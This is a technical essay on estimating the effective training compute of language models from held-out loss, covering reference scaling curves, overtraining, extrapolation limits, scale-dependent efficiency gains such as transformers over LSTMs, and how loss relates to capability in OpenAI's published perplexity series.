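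An interval should show this uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing 4,000 samples of 240 runs with replacement and refitting the law to each. An evaluator can invert every refitted curve and report, say, the middle 90 per cent of the effective compute values. If a sample's fitted E is above the new model's loss, that sample gives no finite value, and the evaluator should count the result as infinite instead of discarding it. For the interval on a step between two models, the evaluator should compute both models' values from the same refitted curve in each sample, because their errors are related.

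A very narrow interval can be a warning sign. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had fewer than 500. The interval was narrow because the optimizer stopped early on the resampled data as well. Even a correct bootstrap assumes that the formula is right, so it's worth repeating the calculation with another plausible formula and publishing both results.

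### Overtrained models

The reference curve uses the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, but many developers deliberately choose a different one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these developers train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Its training compute is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it otherwise follows the Chinchilla recipe, the published law predicts a loss of

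1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084 ≈ 1.949

which is an effective compute of only about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a multiplier of 0.5. With the same training compute, a model with 36 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.923. More text cannot fully make up for the smaller size, because the term for model size stays at 0.175. On these constants, an 8-billion-parameter model can't exceed an effective compute of about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however long the developer trains it.

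Gadre and colleagues provide a general formula. If α and β are equal, the loss at a fixed ratio M of tokens to parameters is

L = E + (a·M^γ + b·M^(−γ))·C^(−γ)

where a and b are constants. More tokens per parameter shift the curve but leave its exponent alone. They found nearly constant exponents in their experiments with 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. If a model has m times the best ratio, comparing this loss with the lowest one gives

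C_eff/C = [2/(m^γ + m^(−γ))]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.15, the multiplier is 0.68 at ten times the best ratio, 0.42 at 32 times and 0.23 at 100 times. A twofold error in the ratio lowers the multiplier by less than 4 per cent, so a reference ladder doesn't need to use exactly the best ratio.

The penalty depends on where the optimum lies. For 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the optimum is about 95 tokens per parameter with the published constants and about 18 with the refit. The 8-billion-parameter model is therefore much further from the optimum under the refit, which gives it a predicted loss of 2.022, an effective compute of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and a multiplier of 0.18.

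A low multiplier may therefore reflect a choice of model size rather than poor methods. To separate the two, the evaluator can also compare the model with reference models that have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Suppose another model of this size and training length has an effective compute of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its multiplier is 5. Under the published constants, this multiplier is the product of 0.5 for overtraining and 10 for better methods. The evaluator should still use the compute-optimal curve to determine effective compute.

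### Beyond the largest reference run

A frontier model's loss may be lower than that of every reference run. If a developer trained the model with 10²⁶ FLOP and its multiplier is ten, a reference run would need 10²⁷ FLOP to match it. An evaluator who can use only 1 per cent of the developer's compute can extend the ladder only to about 10²⁴ FLOP, and must extrapolate the curve about a thousandfold from there.

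A ladder of small runs takes little compute compared with a large training run. The five runs that Gadre and colleagues used to fit their loss curve took about 100 hours on one A100 chip. Ferbach and colleagues used the equivalent of about 22 years on one H100 for their whole project, including all the optimizers they compared. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rate they assume for an H100, a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 32 chip-years and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about 3,200. Real runs usually take longer because they achieve a lower rate.

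The largest run uses most of the ladder's compute. If each budget is three times the one before and has one run, the whole ladder takes 1.5 times the compute of its top run. Searching for the best model size at every budget would multiply that total, so it makes sense to search at small budgets and train one model at each large one. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) tested an algorithm that starts with low-compute runs and chooses which runs to do next. It recovered E and both exponents with less compute than a search over all sizes from the start. This reduces the compute a ladder needs, but is unlikely to close a thousandfold gap.

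Extrapolation can make the answer meaningless. A loss of 1.80 corresponds to 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the published Chinchilla constants, but it is below the irreducible loss in the refit, so no amount of compute would reach it on that curve, even though both curves describe much the same runs. When the new model lies far beyond the ladder, the firmest result is that its effective compute exceeds that of the largest reference run. The evaluator can add an extrapolated value, but should label it as extrapolated and give its ratio to the largest run's compute.

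### When the reference text runs out

A frozen corpus also limits the compute of the ladder's largest run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that makes one pass over D tokens takes 0.3·D² FLOP. C4 (138 billion tokens) is therefore enough for a run of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, RefinedWeb (600 billion) for up to 1.1 × 10²³, and RedPajama (1.15 trillion) for up to 4 × 10²³. A reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens.

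Waiting for more text won't help much. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha et al.) cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3 per cent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. A larger model can't make up for the missing text either, because with the number of tokens D fixed, the loss predicted by the Chinchilla law never falls below E + B/D^β. For 600 billion tokens, that floor is 1.90 with the published constants and 1.92 with the refitted ones.

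Kim and colleagues studied this situation with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Repeating the text lowered the loss at first, but after too many passes the models overfitted and the loss rose. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then tuned the weight decay for each model size, and the largest models did best with about 30 times the usual value. With this change the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

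The floor therefore depends on the recipe as well as the text. If the reference recipe uses standard settings and a new model uses text more efficiently, the new model's loss can be lower than the reference can reach with the same corpus. Its effective compute is then undefined, even if the improvement is modest. Kim and colleagues measure such gains in data instead, by estimating how many tokens the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. Their best combination is equivalent to 5.17 times as much text.

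An evaluator could write a rule for repeating text into the reference recipe. Every point on the curve would then correspond to a run someone could carry out, but the curve would flatten towards a floor, and small errors in loss would become huge errors in compute. Alternatively, the evaluator could extend the curve as though more text of the same kind existed. This assumption is already built into the formula L(C) and keeps the scale usable, but nobody can check the extension by training a model.

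For most purposes, the second assumption is more useful, as long as the measurement report states it. The corpus should be large enough for every run in the ladder, including the held-back one, to use fresh text. The evaluator should also publish the compute at which fresh text would run out, because effective compute above that level refers to runs that nobody could carry out with the frozen corpus.

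## When the compute multiplier changes with scale

A single multiplier describes a training recipe only if the recipe saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and many improvements don't. A change that doubles efficiency in small runs may increase it fivefold in a large run, or not improve it. For the same reason, a series of models can show rapid progress against one reference recipe and none against another.

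### Parallel and diverging curves

Suppose the reference recipe and a new recipe have the same irreducible loss E on the test text, and both follow a power law in compute:

L_ref(C) = E + k_ref·C^(−γ_ref)

L_new(C) = E + k_new·C^(−γ_new)

Model M was trained by the new recipe with compute C_M. Its effective compute is the C_eff at which L_ref(C_eff) = L_new(C_M). E cancels, and solving for C_eff gives

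C_eff = (k_ref/k_new)^(1/γ_ref) · C_M^(γ_new/γ_ref)

Dividing by C_M gives the multiplier:

C_eff/C_M = (k_ref/k_new)^(1/γ_ref) · C_M^(γ_new/γ_ref − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is one and the multiplier is constant. For example, if both exponents are 0.15 and the new recipe cuts the loss above E by 10 per cent at every budget, its multiplier is 2.0 at every budget. If the exponents differ, the multiplier varies as a power of compute. If the exponent is 0.15 for the reference and 0.16 for the new recipe, the multiplier grows by 17 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, and 2.5-fold over a millionfold increase. If the new recipe has the smaller exponent, its multiplier falls with compute and eventually drops below one.

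Both recipes' loss curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes once the irreducible loss, E, is subtracted. The lines are parallel if the compute multiplier is constant, and they diverge or cross if it changes with scale.

Matching a model's loss to a reference curve gives the right effective compute whether or not the multiplier changes with scale, as long as reference runs reach that loss. Errors arise when someone applies a multiplier measured on small runs to large ones, or extends the reference curve far beyond its runs.

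### Transformers against LSTMs

The clearest measured change of slope comes from the comparison of transformers with LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues. Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained both on C4, with a context of 128 tokens and 40 training tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. A third series consisted of transformers with four components returned to roughly their 2017 state. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP:

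| Series | k | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The modern transformer's exponent is 1.39 times the LSTM's, so its multiplier over the LSTM grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above E) and 29 at a loss of 4.4 (2.5 above E). The second value probably involves some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by a rough 6ND count, and the fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

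The two transformer series are nearly parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as scale-invariant. But the 0.004 difference between the two series' exponents would nearly double the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017 version when extrapolated from 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

They then extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, and get a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Switching from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6, including a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models that they took from the literature. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000 times from published models,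 which is about 6.5 times as large.

The total of 3,360 depends heavily on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this gap by 25 per cent in either direction and held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left k alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is the more reasonable error estimate, though it still spans a factor of 74. The second is too wide because changing only the exponent also moves the curve away from the runs they measured.

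### A multiplier that falls and then rises

Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules for splitting compute between parameters and tokens give a multiplier that is not a simple power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the published Chinchilla law is true and that a developer follows Kaplan's rule:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶·C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴·C^0.27

They put these values into the Chinchilla law to get the loss, and calculate how much compute the best split would have needed to reach it. The multiplier M(C) is the developer's compute divided by that amount:

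M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰·C·(28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The formula gives a compute multiplier of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.0 at 10¹⁹, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give almost the same split, so a comparison at that scale would show no gain from the better rule.

This calculation uses one disputed set of constants and no training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also note that nobody knows which rule many of the historical models followed. But the calculation shows that a power law fitted to a few multipliers can fail outside the measured range, even when both recipes use the same architecture.

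### Gains that do not multiply

The total of 3,360 is a product of separate gains, and Gundlach and colleagues found that such products tend to be too high. They reverted one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measured the factor by which efficiency fell. Multiplying these factors by the gain from the LSTM to the older transformer predicted a total gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For the four newer transformer components alone, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

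They attribute this to components being suited to one another. An old part can do more harm in a modern system than it did in the old one, so reverting one part at a time overstates what each part contributed. To allow for this, they scaled down the product of the scale-invariant gains in their total.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the measured values of 7.9 and 1.33 come from the fitted curves, while individual training runs gave 5.9 and 2.7. Based on the individual runs, the four components fall only moderately short of 3.55. Either way, an evaluator who wants the multiplier of a complete recipe should measure the complete recipe.

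### Which recipe's compute to hold fixed

Two recipes with the same loss have two compute values, and the multiplier is their ratio. "The multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP" is therefore ambiguous until someone says which recipe used that much. The constants that Gundlach and colleagues published give:

| Held fixed at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Multiplier |
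|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer's compute | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | about 3,600 |
| The LSTM's compute | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²² | about 365 |

At any amount of compute, the first multiplier equals the second raised to the power γ_new/γ_ref. Here the first multiplier is 365^1.39, or about 3,600. If the curves are parallel, the exponent is 1 and the two multipliers are equal.

Effective compute is calculated with the measured model's compute fixed, so the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM at this budget is 3,600. Hernandez and Brown instead fixed the older recipe's compute to get their factor of 44. Gundlach and colleagues do the same in their formal definition, but they seem to fix the newer recipe's compute in their total. The two scale-dependent changes contribute about 1,300 to that total. For the transformer with 2017 components, the published constants give a multiplier of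 1,400 when the transformer's compute is fixed and 230 when the LSTM's is fixed.

All these numbers are sensitive to rounding. An exponent printed as 0.067 could be anywhere from 0.0665 to 0.0675, and one printed as 0.093 could be anywhere from 0.0925 to 0.0935. With the values of k unchanged, the 3,600 could then be anywhere from 1,600 to 8,200, and the 365 anywhere from 220 to 610. Even within the range of the experiments, the rounded constants give gains of 6.8 and 25, where the paper reports 7.9 and 29. A team that publishes a reference curve should give more digits than seem necessary, along with the losses themselves.

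### How far the evidence reaches

The most serious weakness of the 3,360 estimate is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI objected in its newsletter that an earlier version of the paper used LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP to infer gains at up to 10²³. The slopes might change over that range. Revisions to the paper have also roughly halved the total for 2012 to 2023, which was 6,930 in an earlier version.

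Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent, which would narrow the gap, because they found little research on scaling LSTMs compared with years of work on transformers. On the other hand, the short context may have made the gap look too small. Kaplan's team attributed the transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, and a context of 128 tokens limits that advantage.

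An earlier attempt to classify improvements by their dependence on scale has weaker evidence. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, called an improvement compute-independent if it helps even small models, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute. They tested several changes on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, and the compute-dependent ones had no effect or made the model slightly worse. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a combined gain of 3.5 for three compute-independent changes, compared with 10 to 50 for compute-dependent advances at large scale.

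A critic replied that the team had tested only one compute-dependent change, multi-query attention. It is meant to save memory when a model runs, so its failure to lower the loss is weak evidence about whether it works. The critic also pointed out that researchers had first demonstrated the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. An improvement can become more valuable with scale and still be easy to discover and forecast from small runs.

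The criticism of the experiment is right, and a test at one model size could not have measured a slope. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relies on the literature rather than on tests at several scales. The team's terms also don't match the two cases derived above. The team classifies a gain that starts in small models and accelerates as compute-independent, although its multiplier changes with scale. One of the three changes behind the 3.5× gain was FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations, so at least part of that gain is probably not a saving in FLOP.

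*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, with larger runs and separate tuning for every architecture. The strongest variant copies the middle layers of a transformer partway through training to make the model deeper. It also normalises the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, this variant's multiplier over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 to 1.55. Simply making the standard transformer deeper gave a multiplier of about 1.08 at every budget.

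To test the forecast, Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model of the growing kind with 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP, about eight times the largest fitted budget in that series. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. This supports the claim that the new recipe keeps improving, but the error is significant for effective compute, since 0.03 at a loss of 2.49 corresponds to roughly 50 per cent more compute on the toy reference curve. They also extrapolated the standard transformer's curve to this budget instead of training a matching model, so their multiplier of 1.8 at this budget depends on an untested reference. Their projection of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP extends both curves by nearly four more orders of magnitude.

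Their experiments also show that poor tuning can hide a change of slope. When they gave one of the new architectures the standard transformer's settings, its loss at one small size rose by only 0.0078, but its better exponent disappeared. Qiu and colleagues found something similar for optimizers, as described earlier. An evaluator who finds that a multiplier grows or shrinks should first check that neither recipe's settings get worse with scale.

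The multiplier for mixture-of-experts models may also change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave these models a constant factor of two. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that their advantage over dense models grows with compute, and it predicts a factor above seven at 10²² FLOP for a very sparse design. Replacing two with seven would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, if the gains multiply. The study fitted its law to designs with a factor below six and checked it on designs with larger factors, so the prediction is outside the fitted range, but not far outside.

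It is hard to tell from released models whether the compute multiplier changes with scale, because compute budgets and methods changed together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, assumes that better methods shift the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope. It leaves testing that assumption to future work.

### Gains that shrink

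Filtering training text is the best-documented improvement that can lose its value as compute grows. A strict filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so a long run has to repeat documents. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) compared a filtered collection, about a tenth of the original pool, with the whole pool. The filtered collection gave better results at low compute budgets. By the time the model had seen each filtered example about 32 times, the unfiltered pool worked equally well, and with further training it worked better.

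The reversal would come later with a larger pool, so it depends on the number of repetitions as well as the compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies large compute budgets with scarce data and concludes that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Sufficiently large and well-trained models even gained from text that looks poor. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest this happens because large models have enough spare capacity to absorb bad text.

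The best filter can also become looser as the compute budget grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the best share of documents to keep grows with compute C as C^0.25 on one collection and as C^0.14 on another. At 10²³ FLOP, that means keeping the top 30 per cent of the first and the top 10 per cent of the second. These estimates are for benchmark accuracy, and the best shares for held-out loss could differ.

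If the reference recipe includes a fixed, strict data filter, its loss curve may flatten at large budgets. Every other recipe's multiplier would then rise with scale, even if those recipes had not improved. A frozen recipe can avoid this by including a rule that sets the filter for each budget, just as it sets the learning rate.

A developer can also deliberately shrink the multiplier on one kind of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures the effect of removing training text about a domain that the model should not learn. The filtered models' loss on that domain falls with a smaller exponent than the unfiltered models' loss. Each filtered model therefore has the same loss on that domain as an unfiltered model trained with less compute, and the ratio between the two amounts of compute moves further from one as the models grow. An average over many domains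 would hide most of this effect.

### How the reference affects a step

In the step between two models, the constant k cancels, as in the earlier worked example. On a reference curve with exponent γ, the step from loss L₁ to loss L₂ is

C_eff,2/C_eff,1 = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

If a second reference recipe is three times as efficient as the first at every budget, every effective-compute value measured against it is a third as large, but the ratios between values are the same. If the two references have the same irreducible loss E, they give different ratios only if their slopes differ.

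Suppose the first model's loss above E is 1.14 times the second's. On the transformer curve, the second model has 1.14^(1/0.093), or about 4.1, times the effective compute of the first. On the LSTM curve, the ratio is 1.14^(1/0.067), or about 7.1. The ratio for a given improvement is larger when the reference recipe's loss falls more slowly with compute. Both references still rank the models in the same order, because a lower loss always means more effective compute.

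Small differences between steps build up over a series. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a sequence of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more and more compute and no other changes. Against LSTMs, the multiplier grows by about 63 per cent a year. Against dense transformers it stays at two, on their assumption of a constant gain from mixture-of-experts, so the growth rate is zero. (The rounded exponents and the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute that they cite give 73 per cent instead of 63.)

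*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, illustrates the same effect with invented numbers. If transformers' compute multiplier over LSTMs were ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018, measuring progress relative to LSTMs would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithms since 2018. The gain relative to LSTMs would be real, but it would come from using an old idea with more compute, so it would not be evidence that researchers kept finding new ones.

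Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, applies this to proposals for limiting AI development. Using the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it did historically, and a 155-fold gain if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every seven months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the change to transformers, so progress since then at fixed compute would be much slower still.

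He concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, which weakens the case for also restricting research. But if compute keeps growing, he expects restrictions on research to work less well, because improvements that become more valuable with scale also become easier to notice. For example, even a poorly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM with the amount of compute used today.

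The first conclusion follows if most future gains are scale-dependent. Tillman thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks probably also works better at scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. He also notes that methods available only at much larger budgets could improve efficiency faster than past methods did. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that most gains will be scale-dependent. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI considers better data the more likely explanation.

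### Replacing an old reference

With a less steep reference curve, estimates of effective compute become more extreme as models improve. Using the constants above, a modern transformer trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have an effective compute of about 10³¹ LSTM FLOP. The formula still gives a value, but no one could train an LSTM that large to check it.

Effective compute is undefined if the reference recipe's loss levels off above the new model's loss. The LSTM runs by Gundlach and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they end at roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, where the LSTM curve is still near 4.8. The fitted loss of a modern transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.66. If LSTMs levelled off at 2.7, the transformer's effective compute in LSTM units would be undefined instead of 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the irreducible loss separately for each series and got values close to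 1.9, but they restricted the fit to values between 1.3 and 2.2.

An evaluator eventually has to move to a newer reference recipe. One way to continue the old series is to measure one model against both references, divide its effective compute under the old reference by its effective compute under the new one, and multiply all later measurements on the new scale by that ratio. Statistical offices link old and new price indices in much the same way.

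With parallel curves, it doesn't matter which model provides the link. With different slopes, it matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator replaces the LSTM reference with the modern transformer and then measures a transformer that follows the new reference exactly:

| Method | Effective compute of a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Link at a loss of 5.3 (ratio 7.9) | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
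| Link at a loss of 4.4 (ratio 29) | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Extend the LSTM curve without a link | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

After the link, the new curve determines the size of each step. A model pair that would have counted as a step of 7.1 now counts as 4.1, so the linked series falls further below the old one with every generation. Each further change of reference adds another ratio, whose measurement error affects every later value. After several links, the number no longer measures how much compute any single recipe would need.

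An evaluator could avoid the drift by converting every new measurement with both complete curves, but would then have to extend the old curve into the region where it had stopped being useful.

Recalculating the old values on the new scale is usually better. If the test text has not changed, the evaluator can invert the new curve at each earlier model's saved loss, without rerunning the models. Small new reference runs can extend the curve up to the losses of the weakest old models.

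Recalculation changes published numbers, and may change the size of steps that someone has already based a decision on. The evaluator should keep the old values on record and publish both old and new values for the models that can be measured against both references. If the series must be unbroken, the evaluator should link the old and new values at the most recent model whose loss lies within the range of both sets of reference runs, name that model, and publish the ratio between its two values.

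## Whether equal loss means equal capability

Two models with the same held-out loss have the same effective compute, but they may have different abilities. Loss and ability are closely linked for base models trained in similar ways, but much less so for finished models, which have also been through post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning).

### The case for loss

A benchmark only distinguishes between models that get some of its questions right and some wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks would make little sense, and that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks from those earlier models' time. Loss doesn't have this limitation, because any language model can be scored on the same text.

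Benchmark questions also leak into training data. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, the GPT-4.5 team therefore relied on the loss on OpenAI's own code, which it kept out of the training data.

Loss predicts average test scores fairly well. Gadre and colleagues, whose small ladder of runs appeared earlier, also related a model's loss L to its average error over a set of tasks:

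Err(L) = ε − a·e^(−bL)

where ε, a and b are fitted constants. With this formula they predicted the average error of two larger models from runs that took a twentieth of the compute. Single tasks were harder to predict than the average.

In 2024, Du and colleagues tested whether equal loss means equal ability. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus and compared their scores on 12 English and Chinese tasks at equal loss. Scores depended on loss and hardly at all on model size, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly to the same loss. On several harder tasks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, every model scored near chance until its loss fell below about 2.2, so loss can fall smoothly for a long time before an ability appears.

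### Equal loss with unequal ability

Du and colleagues' models shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. Liu and colleagues had found in 2022 that models with equal loss can differ in capability when they are trained differently. Their models learned to fill in missing words in simplified artificial text, until the loss was almost as low as it could go, a limit called the irreducible loss. Among models with the same loss, those that were larger or had trained for longer after the loss levelled off did better on later tasks. The training algorithm also affected how well they did. Language models trained on real text don't get this close to the irreducible loss, so the experiment shows that such differences are possible but not how large they are in practice.

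One reason for the differences is that loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose model A gives the true next token a probability of 0.9 on 80 per cent of tokens and 0.1 on the rest. Its loss is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303, or 0.54. Model B gives the true token 0.9 on 85 per cent of tokens but only 0.02 on the rest, for a loss of 0.68. B is right more often but has the higher loss because it is more confident when it is wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives the general condition: a more confident new model has lower perplexity than the old one only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. The effect is probably small between two well-trained base models, whose confidence usually fits their accuracy.

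Averaging loss over tokens can also hide differences in capability. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, and only a few depend on a difficult inference. If 1 per cent of tokens are difficult and a model reduces its loss on them from 3 to 1, its average loss falls by only 0.02. In the toy example, that corresponds to about 30 per cent more effective compute, although the model may now solve problems it used to fail. Another model could get the same reduction by predicting punctuation slightly better.

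Differences in training data have the clearest effect. As described earlier, models trained on C4 and RedPajama can have the same loss on one text but quite different benchmark scores. In the same paper, Lourie and colleagues examined published results on many tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

Equal loss is good evidence of equal average ability if the measured model was trained on much the same data as the reference models. The evidence gets weaker as the data differ more, and frontier developers change their data with every generation of models.

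### OpenAI's published losses

Pachocki's essay, published in November 2026, gives the longest public series of losses from a frontier developer. The test text is what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code. Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
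| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that OpenAI tested on open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results on those problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further abilities that he cannot name in advance |

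A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 gives the true next token a probability of 37 per cent, as a geometric mean over all tokens. The probability is 40 per cent at 0.91 and 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He thinks these abilities are latent in the base model and that post-training and prompting bring them out. He also wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

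Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and measured a log-perplexity of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, places this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Such direct comparisons between developers are rare, and this one was only possible because OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the test set.

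METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

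These figures are losses, and OpenAI has published no reference curve to convert them into effective compute. The irreducible loss of its code is also unknown, as Pachocki acknowledges. With the step formula from the previous section and an assumed scaling exponent of 0.15, the steps would be:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | Step from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 |
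|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 82 |

So the same two losses could correspond to a sevenfold or an eightyfold step. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reads the series as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and would like to see the losses plotted against training compute (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Such a plot would show how much of the fall came from larger runs, but it still would not be a reference curve, because the recipe changed from model to model.

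### What critics see in the same graph

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the measure is useful but incomplete. He notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, a larger model, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

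The fitted slope of 0.022 a year supports his claim. Over a little more than three years, it adds up to a decline of about 0.07, roughly the size of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, so there was little steady decline after GPT-4.

The models' abilities changed a great deal over the same years. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 6 hours for GPT-5.2, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 could handle tasks about 90 times as long as GPT-4 could, even though its base model was hardly better at predicting code. Epoch AI also found large gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

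In one case, the model with the lower loss was the less capable one. Mowshowitz puts GPT-4.5's loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5 and dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3, which implies that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 led METR's ranking until Claude Opus 4.6. For the first GPT-5, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers the explanation that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

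Pachocki could reply that GPT-4's base model already had a latent ability to reason, which OpenAI needed three years to bring out. He does say that GPT-4's use of chain-of-thought reasoning motivated the later reasoning models. If so, a base model's loss indicates at most what developers may eventually get out of it. A loss near 0.91 was compatible with task lengths of both 4 minutes and 6 hours, and nobody knows how much further post-training could have taken the same base model.

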